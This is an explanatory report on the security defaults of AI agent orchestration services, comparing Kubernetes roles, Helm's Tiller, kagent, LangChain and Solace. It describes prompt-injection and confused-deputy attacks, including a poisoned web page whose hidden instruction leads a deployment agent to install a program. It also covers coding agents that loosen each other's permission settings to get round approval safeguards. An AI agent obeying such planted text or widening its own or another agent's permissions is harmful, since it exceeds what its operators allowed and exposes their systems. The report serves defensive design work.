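# Default permissions and authentication in systems that orchestrate AI agents

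## What does an orchestration service do, and which of its defaults matter for security?

An orchestration service is software that starts AI agents, gives them work, carries messages between them and stops them when the work ends. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model by a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the outcome goes back to the model. An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as running a command or querying a database. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists the tools it offers and answers calls to them.

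An agent may also start other agents, called sub-agents, or ask the orchestration service to start them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans how to answer the user's query and creates sub-agents that search the web in parallel. After they return their findings, the lead agent either creates more sub-agents or stops, and a final agent matches the claims to their sources before the answer reaches the user. The number of sub-agents is not fixed in advance. A complex question may take more than ten, and early versions of the system started 50 for simple ones. Reid and colleagues, who interviewed companies in mid-2026, found this pattern in commercial coding products and rarely anywhere else, so most organisations are probably still at an early stage of using it.

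People and other programs control the orchestration service through a control interface, which can be a web page, an API (a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs) or a network port. A small installation can run on a laptop. A larger one runs on a cluster, a group of machines that a container orchestrator such as Kubernetes manages as one. Kubernetes starts programs in pods, each holding one or more containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run). It divides the cluster into namespaces, named divisions to which an administrator can limit permissions, and stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. The cluster often belongs to a cloud account (a customer's account with a provider such as Google or Amazon), which may also hold databases and backups. The open-source orchestration service kagent, for example, runs inside Kubernetes and deploys, scales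 and operates agents there.

### One job in an example cluster

Suppose a company's cluster has 10 namespaces, one for each team, and each holds 20 secrets (database passwords, keys for outside services and signing keys), for a total of 200. The `agents` namespace also holds an orchestration service, which can start three agents as pods in the same namespace. The research agent searches the web and reads internal documents. The coding agent edits source code and runs tests. The deployment agent installs new versions of the company's programs in the other nine namespaces.

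A developer on the billing team wants to know whether a date library in the billing program has a known flaw and, if so, wants a fix to review. Handling her request requires the research agent, the coding agent, and seven kinds of credentials (secrets or signed tokens that prove an identity).

1. The developer signs in at the control interface. From then on her browser sends a session token with every request.
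2. The orchestration service sends Kubernetes a request to start two pods, together with the token of its own account in the cluster.
3. Kubernetes starts the pods and places in each a token for that pod's account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, this happens by default, and an administrator who does not want it has to switch it off.
4. Each agent sends its instructions to a language model at an outside provider, with the company's key for that provider. KodeKloud, a training company, teaches users of kagent to store this key as a secret in the cluster.
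5. The research agent calls a search tool on an MCP server and presents a token for that server. The server passes the query to a search company with a key of its own.
6. The research agent returns its findings to the orchestration service, which hands them to the coding agent. The coding agent fetches the billing program's source with a token for the code repository, changes two lines, runs the tests and uploads the proposed change.
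7. The coding agent reports back, again with the token from step 3 as proof of where the message came from. The service shows the developer a summary and a link, then deletes both pods.

The developer handled one of these credentials and may not know that the others exist. The credentials also stop working at different times. Kubernetes ties each pod's token to the pod, so once the service deletes the pod, any program that checks tokens with Kubernetes will reject that token. Kubernetes did not issue the repository token and cannot invalidate it, so it works until it expires or someone revokes it.

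### Identity, permission and misplaced trust

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether that requester may do what they requested. *Access Control*, a guide from the Swiss cloud provider Switch, phrases these as "Who are you?" and "Are you allowed to do this?", then describes a further Kubernetes check on the content of the request. Suppose a trainee signs in to the example service with a valid password and orders the deployment agent to replace the billing program. Authentication succeeds because he is who he claims to be, but authorization should fail. Authorization depends on authentication, because a service with no login has no basis for treating the trainee differently from the head of operations or a stranger. But a service can authenticate its callers and still let each of them do anything.

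Permission for one step of a task, such as reading a document, need not include permission for the next, such as sending it elsewhere. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Zhou and Zhang follow an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, and they identify separate authorization decisions for reading the records, sending them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent, and delivering the result. Similarly, the research agent in the example cluster may read internal documents and use a search engine, but neither permission allows it to paste a confidential paragraph into a search query.

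A service account is a program's identity, and in Kubernetes each one belongs to a single namespace. The example company could create one for each agent, named `research`, `coding` and `deployment`. Sharing one account among all three agents would be less work, but the cluster's log would then show the same name whether the coding agent or the deployment agent deleted something. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore also as its "unit of accountability". Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the ways an organisation loses the link between an agent's action and the person who answers for it.

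An identity can do nothing useful until someone attaches permissions to it, usually as a role, which is a named set of permissions. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC stands for role-based access control) gives the example of a role called "pod-reader", which lets a user called jane read the pods in one namespace when an administrator attaches it to her there. The administrator can also attach a role across the whole cluster. A role that permits reading secrets lets the example service read 20 secrets if the administrator attaches it only in the `agents` namespace, and 200 if the administrator attaches it cluster-wide. The widest role, cluster-admin, permits every action on every resource in the cluster.

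The usual rule for deciding what a role should contain is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Nothing in the research agent's work requires Kubernetes, so its service account can do without any role. For this job, the coding agent needs to write only to the billing team's repository. In general, agents make the rule harder to apply, because the permissions a task needs depend on the steps the model chooses, and often nobody knows those steps when the agent starts.

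A program with correct permissions can still be a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks that authority. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having one authority from its user and another from its licence, with no way to specify which of them a particular write relied on.

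Reid and colleagues describe the same failure between agents. An agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate because developers do not generally train language models to question the authority behind a prompt. In the example cluster, the research agent might read a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to install a program. The instruction ends up in the findings that reach the deployment agent, which installs the program. Every credential used is genuine, even though the research agent has no permission to install anything. In a variant, an agent that may start sub-agents creates its own deputy by configuring a sub-agent with the permission it lacks.

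### The four defaults

A default is the setting that applies when the person installing the software doesn't change it. Most of an orchestration service's defaults, such as those for colours, timeouts and log files, have little effect on security, but four matter a great deal.

The first default controls who can give the service instructions. A control interface can require a login or accept requests from anyone who can reach it, and some services have required no login by default. It can also accept connections only from its own machine or from every network that machine is connected to. In the job above, this default determines whether step 1 happens. Without step 1, a stranger's request enters at step 2 and proceeds exactly as the developer's did.

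The service's own permissions also matter. The example service has to start and stop pods in `agents`. The developer's job doesn't require it to read the payroll team's database password, but a service with cluster-admin can read that password and the other 199 secrets, and so can anyone who gains control of the service. The service's permissions may also extend beyond the cluster. kagent's installation settings let an operator tie the service accounts of its controller and web interface to Google Cloud identities, which have whatever permissions the company has given them in its cloud account.

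The orchestration service also influences what access each agent receives. If the request for a pod names no service account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account, which has almost no permissions. But the orchestration service writes that request and can name an account with broad rights, including its own. It may also copy the model provider's key or the repository token into the pod, and it does so for each agent it starts. If a service started 50 sub-agents, as Anthropic's early versions did, and gave them all the same repository token, 50 programs that read web pages written by strangers would each have access to a copy.

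Finally, tools and other agents have defaults for what they accept. An MCP server can answer every call, require a valid token, or check the token against the particular call. Zhou and Zhang show why a valid token may not be enough. If a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system turns that permission into a general token for sending mail, a mail service that checks the token correctly would still deliver the summary to Bob as well. Agents that receive requests are even less strict. Reid and colleagues report that they tend to treat whatever reaches them as already approved.

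These settings compound, and a strict choice in one place can limit the damage from a careless one elsewhere. If the control interface is open but the service's role covers only `agents`, a stranger can run up the company's bill with the model provider and perhaps read 20 secrets. If the role is cluster-admin, the same stranger controls the whole cluster. A strict login keeps the stranger out of a cluster-admin service, but an attacker may still gain control of the cluster through one stolen session token or one poisoned web page that an agent passes along. A password can't stop the poisoned page, because that attack begins after the login.

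### Why the unchanged setting matters

Defaults matter because they apply to every installation that nobody reconfigures. Suppose 1,000 companies install an orchestration service and 400 of them keep its default permissions. The developers have then decided, with one line in a configuration file, what the software may do in 400 clusters they have never seen. Those 400 companies are also unlikely to be the ones that watch their clusters most closely.

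Installation methods also favor broad default permissions. According to kagent's documentation, everything works after a single install command, which is convenient but leaves operators little occasion to think about roles. Mori (2026), a contributor to the project, added settings that let operators restrict kagent's tools to a read-only role, or stop the installer from creating roles so that they can supply their own. The project merged the change on 20 February 2026 but kept cluster-admin as the default for backward compatibility.

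A fair argument for that decision is that existing users had built on the wide role, and a narrower default would have broken some of their installations at the next upgrade. New users whose first agent fails with a permission error may also give up on the software, or attach cluster-admin by hand and never narrow the permissions. But a default that is too narrow is easier to notice and fix, because the operator gets an error message that usually names the missing permission and can add it in a few minutes. A default that is too wide produces no error, so nothing alerts the operator that the service could read 200 secrets and needed only three.

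## What defaults did container orchestrators arrive at?

Kubernetes developers also had to choose between defaults that spare new users permission errors and defaults that limit damage. Early versions had permissive defaults, and later ones tightened most of them. A program installed on a new cluster today can do almost nothing to that cluster until someone gives it a role. But add-ons that companies install have often brought broad permissions back.

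### The path of a request

Kubernetes receives requests through its API server, the cluster's equivalent of an orchestration service's control interface. Suppose the deployment agent in the example cluster is installing a new version of the billing program. It opens an encrypted connection to the API server, presents its service account's token, and asks to change an object in the `billing` namespace. According to Kubernetes, the request then goes through three stages.

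1. In authentication, the API server tries one or more modules in turn until one of them accepts the credential. The result is a username, here the one that belongs to the account `deployment` in `agents`. A request with an invalid token ends at this point with error code 401.
2. In authorization, the API server looks for a permission that covers this user, this action and this object. If it finds none, it returns error code 403.
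3. In the admission check, further modules examine the content of the request and can change or reject it. A role can permit the deployment agent to change programs in `billing`, but it can't require that new versions come from the company's own store of approved programs. An admission check can.

Kubernetes roles can grant permissions but not deny them. An account can do whatever any of its roles allows, so adding a narrow role doesn't cancel a wide one. Admission checks can block a request, and a refusal by any one module is enough. However, they apply only to requests that create, change, delete or connect to something, not to reads. If the deployment agent's role lets it read the payroll team's database password, no admission check will prevent that, so the role has to be narrow.

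### What a caller can do without a role

By default, the API server assigns a request with no credential to a user called `system:anonymous` and goes on to authorization instead of rejecting the request outright. Under role-based access control, Kubernetes lets this user read only non-sensitive information about the cluster, such as its version number (an example from Wiz, a cloud security company). Until Kubernetes 1.14, anonymous callers could also list the operations that the API offers.

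Kubernetes' *KEP-4633* (2024), a design proposal on anonymous access, explains that many operators can't switch anonymous requests off entirely because load balancers and other programs check the API server's health without logging in. The proposal added a setting that limits anonymous requests to named paths, such as the three health checks. The setting became stable in version 1.34, and Google's and Amazon's managed Kubernetes services use it. The developers explicitly left the general default unchanged, so on a cluster that nobody has configured, an anonymous caller can still send a request to any path, and the cluster relies on its roles to block it.

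A newly created service account has a valid credential but few permissions. It can read basic information about itself and the list of API operations. If the account is outside `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, someone must attach a role before it can do anything else. If the research agent, whose account has no role, requests the secrets in the `agents` namespace, it gets a 403 error.

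The Kubernetes documentation says that narrow roles take more effort to administer, and it ranks the ways of granting them by safety. The safest is to create an account for one application and attach the role to that account. Attaching the role to the namespace's default account is less safe. In the example cluster, an administrator might give the default account in `agents` permission to read secrets in order to get one agent working. Every agent that someone later starts there without naming an account would then have that permission too.

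### The rule against escalation

Without a safeguard, a program that can create roles could give itself any permission. Kubernetes prevents this by letting no one create or change a role unless they already hold every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. The same condition applies to attaching a role, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the rule by attaching cluster-admin, which already exists in every cluster.

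Suppose the company lets the deployment agent create and attach roles in `billing`, so that each new program there can have its own account. The agent can manage programs in that namespace but can't read secrets. It then reads a poisoned web page and tries to create a role that reads secrets and attach it to itself. The API server refuses, even though the agent is allowed to create roles. The company didn't have to anticipate the attack, and the check applies even if the cluster doesn't use roles for authorization.

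Administrators can make exceptions to this rule. The `escalate` permission lets its holder put any permission into a role, and `bind` lets its holder attach roles that exceed their own rights. An administrator can limit `bind` to particular roles, so that a team leader, for example, can hand out only three standard roles in one namespace. The rule also applies only when someone writes or attaches a role. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists other permissions that can give their holders rights beyond their own, including permission to impersonate another user, to issue tokens for existing service accounts, and to create pods, which can run under any account in their namespace.

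The rule creates a problem on a new cluster, because the first administrator has to grant permissions that nobody yet holds. Kubernetes solves this with a group called `system:masters`, whose members skip the role checks. An administrator can't revoke this access by deleting roles or their attachments, and the API server never sends these users' requests to any outside program the company has connected to make authorization decisions. Kubernetes therefore advises against adding users to the group. An orchestration service with a credential from this group would be worse than one with cluster-admin, which an administrator can at least detach.

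### Tokens that belong to one pod

Kubernetes also made a stolen token less useful to an attacker. A pod's token used to identify only its service account. Now it also identifies the pod it was issued for, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. An admission check can therefore distinguish two pods that share an account. If an orchestration service started 50 sub-agents under one account, such a check could let each of them change only its own records.

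The other improvement is a shorter token lifetime, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. According to VPN Central's *Hackers are using Kubernetes misconfigurations to move from containers into cloud accounts*, Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones that Kubernetes places in the pod. Neither improvement reduces what a token permits while it is valid, so a thief who steals a short-lived token with cluster-admin still has enough time to create a permanent account.

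### How the defaults became narrow

Early Kubernetes had several weak access controls. *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API* (Walton, 2018) reproduces documentation for a second port on the API server that used no encryption and skipped both authentication and authorization. By default, the port accepted connections only from the server's own machine, so an attacker needed access to that machine first. The kubelet, the program that starts pods on each machine (or node), was more exposed. Unit 42 recalls that kubelets accepted requests without a login, and argues that there was little reason to keep roles narrow in such clusters. Many older clusters also had policies that gave every service account full access to the API.

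Role-based access control became the default in Kubernetes 1.6, and programs that had always received full access began to fail. The Kubernetes documentation describes a gradual transition in which the administrator runs the old policies and the new roles side by side, and a request succeeds if either allows it. The API server can log each request that the roles alone would have refused. The administrator adds the missing roles one by one and removes the old policies when no more such requests appear in the log.

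In version 1.22, after a vulnerability was discovered, the developers removed the permission to edit certain lists of network addresses from two standard roles, but only in new clusters. Upgraded clusters kept the permission until an administrator removed it.

Both cases weaken kagent's reason for keeping cluster-admin as the default, which was backward compatibility. New users have no existing setup to break, so a project can give them a narrow role from the start and leave upgraded installations as they were. The developers then have to maintain and document two behaviours, and old installations may keep broad permissions for years.

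### Tiller

The closest precedent for an over-privileged orchestration service comes from Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. Helm installs programs from charts, packages that describe the objects a program needs. In version 2, users ran commands on their own machines, and Tiller, a component inside the cluster, carried them out.

Helm acknowledged in its version 2 documentation that the default installation applied no security configuration. Users outside the cluster had to authenticate to the API server to reach Tiller, Helm's server component. Inside the cluster, any process could connect to Tiller's port and send it commands without authenticating. Tiller ran these commands with the permissions of its own service account because it could not apply the requester's.

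Tiller's permissions were usually broad. According to *Securing Helm*, an article on Linux.com, a default Tiller had the equivalent of root (unrestricted) access if the cluster did not use role-based access control. On clusters that did, the operator had to attach a role, and the first example in Helm's *Role-based Access Control* attached cluster-admin. The guide also explained that Tiller did not need cluster-admin and showed how to confine it to one namespace. But in *Pro-Tip*, Spencer (2019) called cluster-admin the common practice. That is one practitioner's impression, not a count, but operators would probably use the guide's first example if it worked.

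This made Tiller a confused deputy. Suppose the example company had installed Tiller with cluster-admin permissions. The research agent's account has no role, so the API server would refuse its request for the payroll team's database password. But a process in the research agent's pod could ask Tiller to install a chart containing a program that reads the password and sends it elsewhere. The API server would check Tiller's permissions and, because cluster-admin permits everything, allow each of Tiller's requests.

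Helm's developers recommended several precautions for shared clusters, including a separate Tiller for each team, with its own certificate and a limited role. These worked, but installation then took several steps instead of one line, and some charts and tools built for the default installation stopped working. The developers later explained that they had chosen a permissive default because there were so many possible security policies, and that it let newcomers experiment without first learning the security controls. They conceded that this default could give users unintended permissions.

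Helm's developers removed Tiller in Helm 3 after finding that the command on the user's machine could fetch information from the API server, prepare the objects locally, and store a record of the installation in the cluster. Each request now carries the user's credential, and Kubernetes applies that user's roles. With this design, the process in the research agent's pod would again have an account with no role, and its requests would get a 403 error.

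An orchestration service for agents can copy only part of this solution. Installing a chart is usually quick, and the user is there when it happens, but an agent may work for hours after the developer has closed her laptop. The service therefore needs some identity of its own, though that doesn't mean it should use that identity for every request it makes on someone's behalf.

### Add-ons with administrator rights

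Narrow defaults in Kubernetes do not help much if the software around it installs wide permissions. In *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*, Palo Alto Networks researchers Avrahami and Ben Hai (2022) measured how often this happened in eight popular platforms as of February 2022. Four were managed services or distributions (Microsoft's AKS, Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE and Red Hat's OpenShift), and four were network add-ons (Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net).

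The researchers asked what an attacker could do after breaking out of a container and taking over its node. The attacker would hold the tokens of every pod on that node. Some pods are there by chance, but infrastructure components often run as a DaemonSet, which places a copy of the same pod on every node, so the attacker would find their tokens on any compromised node. The researchers sorted permissions by the attacks they made possible: changing identities or roles, obtaining other accounts' tokens, running commands in other pods, and moving pods between nodes. They then checked each platform's DaemonSets for these permissions.

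Five of the eight platforms installed powerful credentials on every node by default. In four of those five, the credentials were equivalent to an administrator's, meaning that someone holding them could take control of the cluster in a few easy steps. The researchers' table of fixes lists six affected platforms, apparently because it includes GKE with an optional network layer.

In Cilium, permissions that looked harmless could be combined to gain administrator rights. Its DaemonSet could delete pods and update the recorded status of nodes. An attacker who controlled one node could use the DaemonSet's token to report that every other node had no capacity left, and then delete the pod of Cilium's operator, a more powerful component. Kubernetes would recreate that pod on the attacker's node, the only one that seemed to have room. The operator's token could read secrets, including the token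 of a built-in Kubernetes controller that held the `escalate` permission. That permission exempted the controller from the rule against escalation, so the attacker could use its token to write administrator rights into the controller's own role.

The platforms' developers fixed these problems in three ways. Some removed unnecessary permissions, such as Cilium's permission to delete pods. Google moved the sensitive work from the DaemonSet to the cluster's central components. Amazon and Microsoft added admission checks, and Microsoft's check used the pod's name in the token to let each pod update only the node it ran on. Unit 42 later reported that the platforms had addressed every attack it had identified, most of them by default and one through an optional add-on.

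The sample is small, at eight platforms, and the figures are from early 2022. They also apply only when an attacker has already escaped from a container, which requires a separate flaw or misconfiguration. But these were the most popular platforms, built by teams with security experts, and half of them granted excessive permissions. Smaller projects are unlikely to have done better, and Yang (2023) found that many third-party applications for Kubernetes also held excessive permissions, which an attacker could combine across applications.

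### RBAC Buster

Aqua Security's *First-Ever Attack Leveraging Kubernetes RBAC to Backdoor Clusters*, published in April 2023, describes attackers who exploited broad permissions that operators themselves had granted. It reports an attack on a honeypot, a cluster that the company had deliberately left open to watch attackers. Anonymous callers had administrator-level permissions there, so the attacker needed no credential.

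The attacker listed the cluster's secrets, looked around `kube-system`, and tried to delete programs that Aqua's researchers took to be other criminals' software. Then he created a cluster-wide role with nearly all permissions and a service account called `kube-controller`. He linked them with a binding whose name resembled those of Kubernetes' built-in controllers. This account would have let him back in even if anonymous access had been closed. Finally, he used a DaemonSet to run cryptocurrency miners on every node. Later that day, someone tried the Amazon keys that the researchers had left in the cluster as bait.

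Aqua's researchers named the campaign RBAC Buster and found signs of the same attacker in 60 other exposed clusters. They also counted 14,399 downloads of the attacker's container image over five months, but that is a poor measure of how many victims there were, since one cluster can download an image many times.

Red Hat correctly objected that the attack exploited a misconfiguration, not a flaw in Kubernetes. By default, anonymous callers can't read secrets or create pods, so somebody must have granted the extra permissions in each of these clusters. The rule against escalation didn't stop the attacker because the anonymous user already had the permissions he put into his role.

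Still, the default made the mistake easier. Kubernetes treats callers without a credential as a named user, so an administrator can attach a role to that user and, with one careless command, open the cluster to everyone who can reach it. The developers who proposed limiting anonymous requests cited a production cluster where someone had attached cluster-admin to `system:anonymous`. With their setting, an anonymous request to any path not on the list fails at authentication, whatever roles that user has. An orchestration service could do the same from its first release by answering health checks without a login and rejecting every other anonymous request before it checks permissions.

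### What Kubernetes leaves open

Several defaults remain permissive even on a current, correctly installed cluster. One is the token automatically placed in every pod, which the research agent never needs. The token gives almost no access while the agent's account has no role, but if someone assigns the account a role, the token carries that role's permissions.

Kubernetes also relies on the operator to restrict what a pod may do to its node. A user who can create privileged pods, which run with few of the usual restrictions, can take over a node. Kubernetes publishes security standards that forbid such pods, but an administrator has to enforce them. It warns that boundaries within a namespace are weak and recommends separate namespaces for programs that deserve different levels of trust. By that advice, the example company should not have put its orchestration service in the same namespace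 as agents that read strangers' web pages.

Some permissions also allow more than their names suggest. Permission to list secrets reveals their contents. The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` lets its holder run commands in every pod on the nodes it covers, and these commands bypass admission checks and don't appear in the audit log. An operator who picks "read-only" permissions for a monitoring agent could grant this one by accident. According to Xygeni's *Anonymous authentication on Kubelet server is allowed*, a kubelet still accepts anonymous requests by default.

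Traffic between pods is the largest gap for a company that runs agents. Any pod can connect to any other pod in any namespace unless an administrator adds network policies and the cluster's network add-on enforces them. Roles don't restrict these connections, because they govern only requests to the API server. This open network is why any process in the cluster could reach Tiller. In the example cluster, the research agent's account can't read any secrets, but its pod can connect to the payroll team's database, which is protected only by its own password. The pod can also connect to the orchestration service's control interface, which is unprotected if it has no login.

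## How do agent frameworks differ from container orchestrators?

Agent frameworks are the libraries and servers that developers use to build orchestration services. Like Kubernetes, they start workers, connect them and collect their results, but a model chooses what each worker does next. By default, they also check far fewer requests than Kubernetes does, and the use of a model only partly explains this difference.

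### One job in two systems

Suppose the billing developer from the example cluster wants a worker that reads the billing repository and lists every function that uses the date library. In Kubernetes, she asks the API server to create a pod that runs the company's scanning program under the account `research`. The API server checks her credential and her permission to create pods in `agents`. If the company has added an admission check for it, the server also checks whether the scanner comes from the approved store. It doesn't check whether she may use `research`, because permission to create pods in a namespace lets her run them under any account there.

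The running scanner then sends a repository token to the code host. Kubernetes is not involved in that connection, so only the code host checks the token. If the scanner tried to start a second pod, the API server would refuse because `research` has no role attached to it.

*AgentKernel* (2026), which presents a design for an agent operating system, lists frameworks from LangChain among the widely adopted ones. LangChain's Agent Server receives requests over the network, and developers can use its Deep Agents library to build agents that delegate work to sub-agents.

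1. The developer's request reaches Agent Server. LangChain's hosted version requires an API key, but a self-hosted server has no authentication by default. The installer can write a function that checks credentials, though a tutorial from LangChain limits this feature to hosted and enterprise deployments. Other companies would have to put a login in front of the server.
2. The server starts the main agent. The installer can write more functions that decide who may start runs or read stored conversations.
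3. The main agent's model decides to delegate and calls a tool named `task`, which starts a sub-agent. By default, nothing in this step depends on who asked for the job.
4. The sub-agent fetches the repository through a tool. Deep Agents passes every sub-agent the same context values that the main agent received. If the company put a repository token there, the code host sees the same token whichever agent makes the call.
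5. The sub-agent's answer returns to the main agent as the result of the `task` call.

The code host checks a token under both Kubernetes and LangChain. Kubernetes also checks the developer when the worker starts, and the worker whenever it makes a request to the cluster. A self-hosted LangChain server does neither by default, but LangChain lets developers write rules for which files and directories an agent's built-in tools may read or change.

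### Role checks in Solace Agent Mesh

Solace Agent Mesh, another orchestration service, can check much more. According to Solace's *Enabling Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a role can limit which agents a user may call and which tools she may run. The limit on agents also applies when one agent delegates to another. With these checks on, the billing developer would need permission to use the repository reader even if another agent called it for her.

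A new installation enforces none of this. The default authorization type is `none`, which gives every user every permission. To change that, the operator has to select role-based authorization, supply files that define roles and assign them to users, and enable the trust manager, which carries signed information about the requester between components. The trust manager is also off by default. If the operator defines roles but forgets to enable it, the service skips the checks and allows every call. If the path to the role file is wrong, the service loads no roles and denies everyone. An operator will probably notice the wrong path the same day, but could run the service for months without noticing that the trust manager is off.

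Even with the checks on, Solace checks a user's permission to run a workflow, a predefined series of steps, only when the workflow starts. If the example company built a workflow that reads a repository and then installs a fix, a developer who is allowed to run it could trigger the deployment agent without having permission to call that agent directly. That may be what the company wants, as long as the workflow's designer considered who would run it.

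Solace by default runs requests with no signed-in user, such as automatic notifications from other programs, as a built-in system user. This user can call every agent that doesn't require an extra permission. To avoid a confused deputy, Solace also uses a system user for messages in shared Slack and Teams channels, so a task there can't use the asker's credentials or reach her private data. But everyone in the channel then gets the system user's access, so this offers little protection unless the company narrows that user's role.

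### The two designs side by side

| | Kubernetes | LangChain's Deep Agents |
|---|---|---|
| What starts | A fixed program image | A model with instructions and tools, which chooses its actions as it runs |
| Who may start more workers | An account whose role permits creating pods | Any agent with the `task` tool, when its model decides to |
| Each worker's identity | A service account and a token tied to the pod | A name in the run's metadata |
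| Where permission settings are | In the cluster, behind the API server | In the application's code; many coding agents use files in the project folder |
| Whether text the worker reads can change what it does | Only as far as the program's code allows | Yes, within the limits of its tools |

A reviewer can read a scanning program before it runs and learn which files it will open and which servers it will contact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) contrasts such code with an agent, whose behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything it reads during the task. The contrast isn't absolute, since a build server also runs whatever commands it finds in a repository. But those commands stay the same until someone edits them, while an agent may take different steps each time it runs on the same repository.

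Kubernetes roles, which administrators fix at deployment, suit AI agents poorly. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes permissions that also depend on the agent's current goal, its step in the task and the data it has already read.

Kubernetes can already limit the parameters of individual actions on its own objects, though not those of a tool that sends mail. Podala Narasimha describes an admission policy that applies only to accounts in the `agents` namespace. It lets them change how many copies of a program run, but not reduce the number to zero or delete the program. A Kubernetes role can't forbid setting the number to zero while allowing other changes to it. The policy is evidence against the claim in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) that cluster orchestrators don't limit the parameters of individual actions. Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how many attacks such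 policies would stop.

A Kubernetes program would need permission to create pods, whereas a model in Deep Agents can start sub-agents by default. The framework adds the `task` tool and a general-purpose sub-agent unless the developer switches them off. If the developer also adds a code interpreter, the model can write a loop that starts one sub-agent for every file in a directory. LangChain describes the word "workflow" in a request as a useful trigger for this behaviour, because the model has built-in instructions to treat it as a signal.

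Frameworks also differ in what they give these workers. In Deep Agents, a sub-agent that continues its parent's conversation inherits all the tools the developer gave the parent, unless the developer specifies others. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a default research sub-agent that can only list, read and search files, according to UK AISI's *Deep Agent*. That sub-agent would be enough for the billing developer's job. Inspect also includes a general sub-agent that inherits its parent's tools, and the parent's model decides when to delegate.

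A tool shared by several LangChain agents can read the name of the agent that called it, and the developer can make the tool behave differently for each. The log also links each sub-agent to the `task` call that started it, which is useful after an incident. But the name is a label inside the application, not a credential. An external database checks whatever credential the tool presents, so it can't distinguish between agents that use the same one.

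### When one agent can edit another's settings

Many coding agents keep their permission settings in files beside the code they edit. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had shown that a hidden instruction could make an agent loosen its own settings, and vendors began to require the user's approval for such changes. His Embrace The Red blog post *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes a way around this protection when a developer uses two coding agents on the same project. An attacker's text makes the first agent loosen the second agent's settings. The second agent loads the new settings when the developer next uses it, and can then loosen the first agent's settings.

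Willison (2025) wrote in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensible agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that running several together made them vulnerable again. Kaplan (2026) tested the technique six months later and reported in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that it still worked. These were researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real victims. Rehberger reported his demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

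Widening another agent's permissions is much harder through the Kubernetes API than through a configuration file on a developer's laptop. In Kubernetes, a research agent would need permission to edit or attach roles before it could widen a coding agent's role, and the rule against escalation would still stop it from granting rights it didn't hold. On the laptop, both agents run under the developer's account, and the operating system checks only whether that account may write the file. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration and having agents propose changes to files before writing them.

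### Can an orchestration layer refuse a tool call?

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that agent frameworks cannot provide authorization at all. A framework turns a model's reasoning into a proposed action and assumes that the action may go ahead. Authorization has to happen later, just before the action takes effect, and it has to consider the exact action *A*, the current policies *P* and the state of the system *S*. Fatmi writes the requirement as

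Exec(*A*) ⇔ B(*A*, *P*, *S*) = PERMIT,

which means that the action runs if, and only if, the decision function B permits it. The function can also deny the action or defer it, for example until a person approves. Before the decision, the system converts differently worded requests for the same action into one standard form, so that rewording a request can't change the answer. Because a framework's work ends with the proposal, Fatmi concludes that refusal is "structurally impossible" there.

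The argument holds for a framework that only plans and hands its plan to another program, but not for an orchestration service that also runs the tools. There, the model outputs a tool name and arguments, and the surrounding software makes the call. That software can first check the call against a policy and refuse it. Solace does this with tool permissions, and Deep Agents does it with file rules.

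Fatmi's own design allows for this. One deployment option puts the decision function inside the agent's runtime (the software that runs the model's loop), and Fatmi elsewhere allows orchestration frameworks to include "an equivalent enforcement hook". If adding such a hook counts as adding the missing boundary, the claim is true by definition and gives developers no reason to think that an orchestration service can't contain the check. Fatmi is also affiliated with the company that makes Faramesh, and that company has an interest in presenting the boundary as a separate product.

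The argument about bypassing the check is stronger. Suppose the orchestration service approves the coding agent's request to run tests, and the agent's pod holds the repository token. A test script can use that token to contact the code host directly, while the service receives only the request to run tests. Fatmi proposes that tools should reject any call without a signed permit for that exact action, or that the system should issue credentials only after permitting the action.

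In Fatmi's test on one computer, a tool built this way rejected all 10,000 direct calls, and the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. But Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. The test also can't show what happens when tools ignore permits, because the design assumes they obey them.

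Podala Narasimha proposes closing this route in a cluster by giving the agents' pods no network path to the API server and keeping credentials in separate tool servers. Agents reach those servers only through a gateway that checks each call and its arguments. An orchestration service could include that gateway, so it could both run the tools and authorize their use, provided its workers hold no credentials of their own and have no other way to reach the same systems. *AgentKernel* describes security in current frameworks as anything from absent to an optional enterprise plugin, which is more accurate than Fatmi's account, but developers could build frameworks with stronger security.

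### Agents as programs under an operating system

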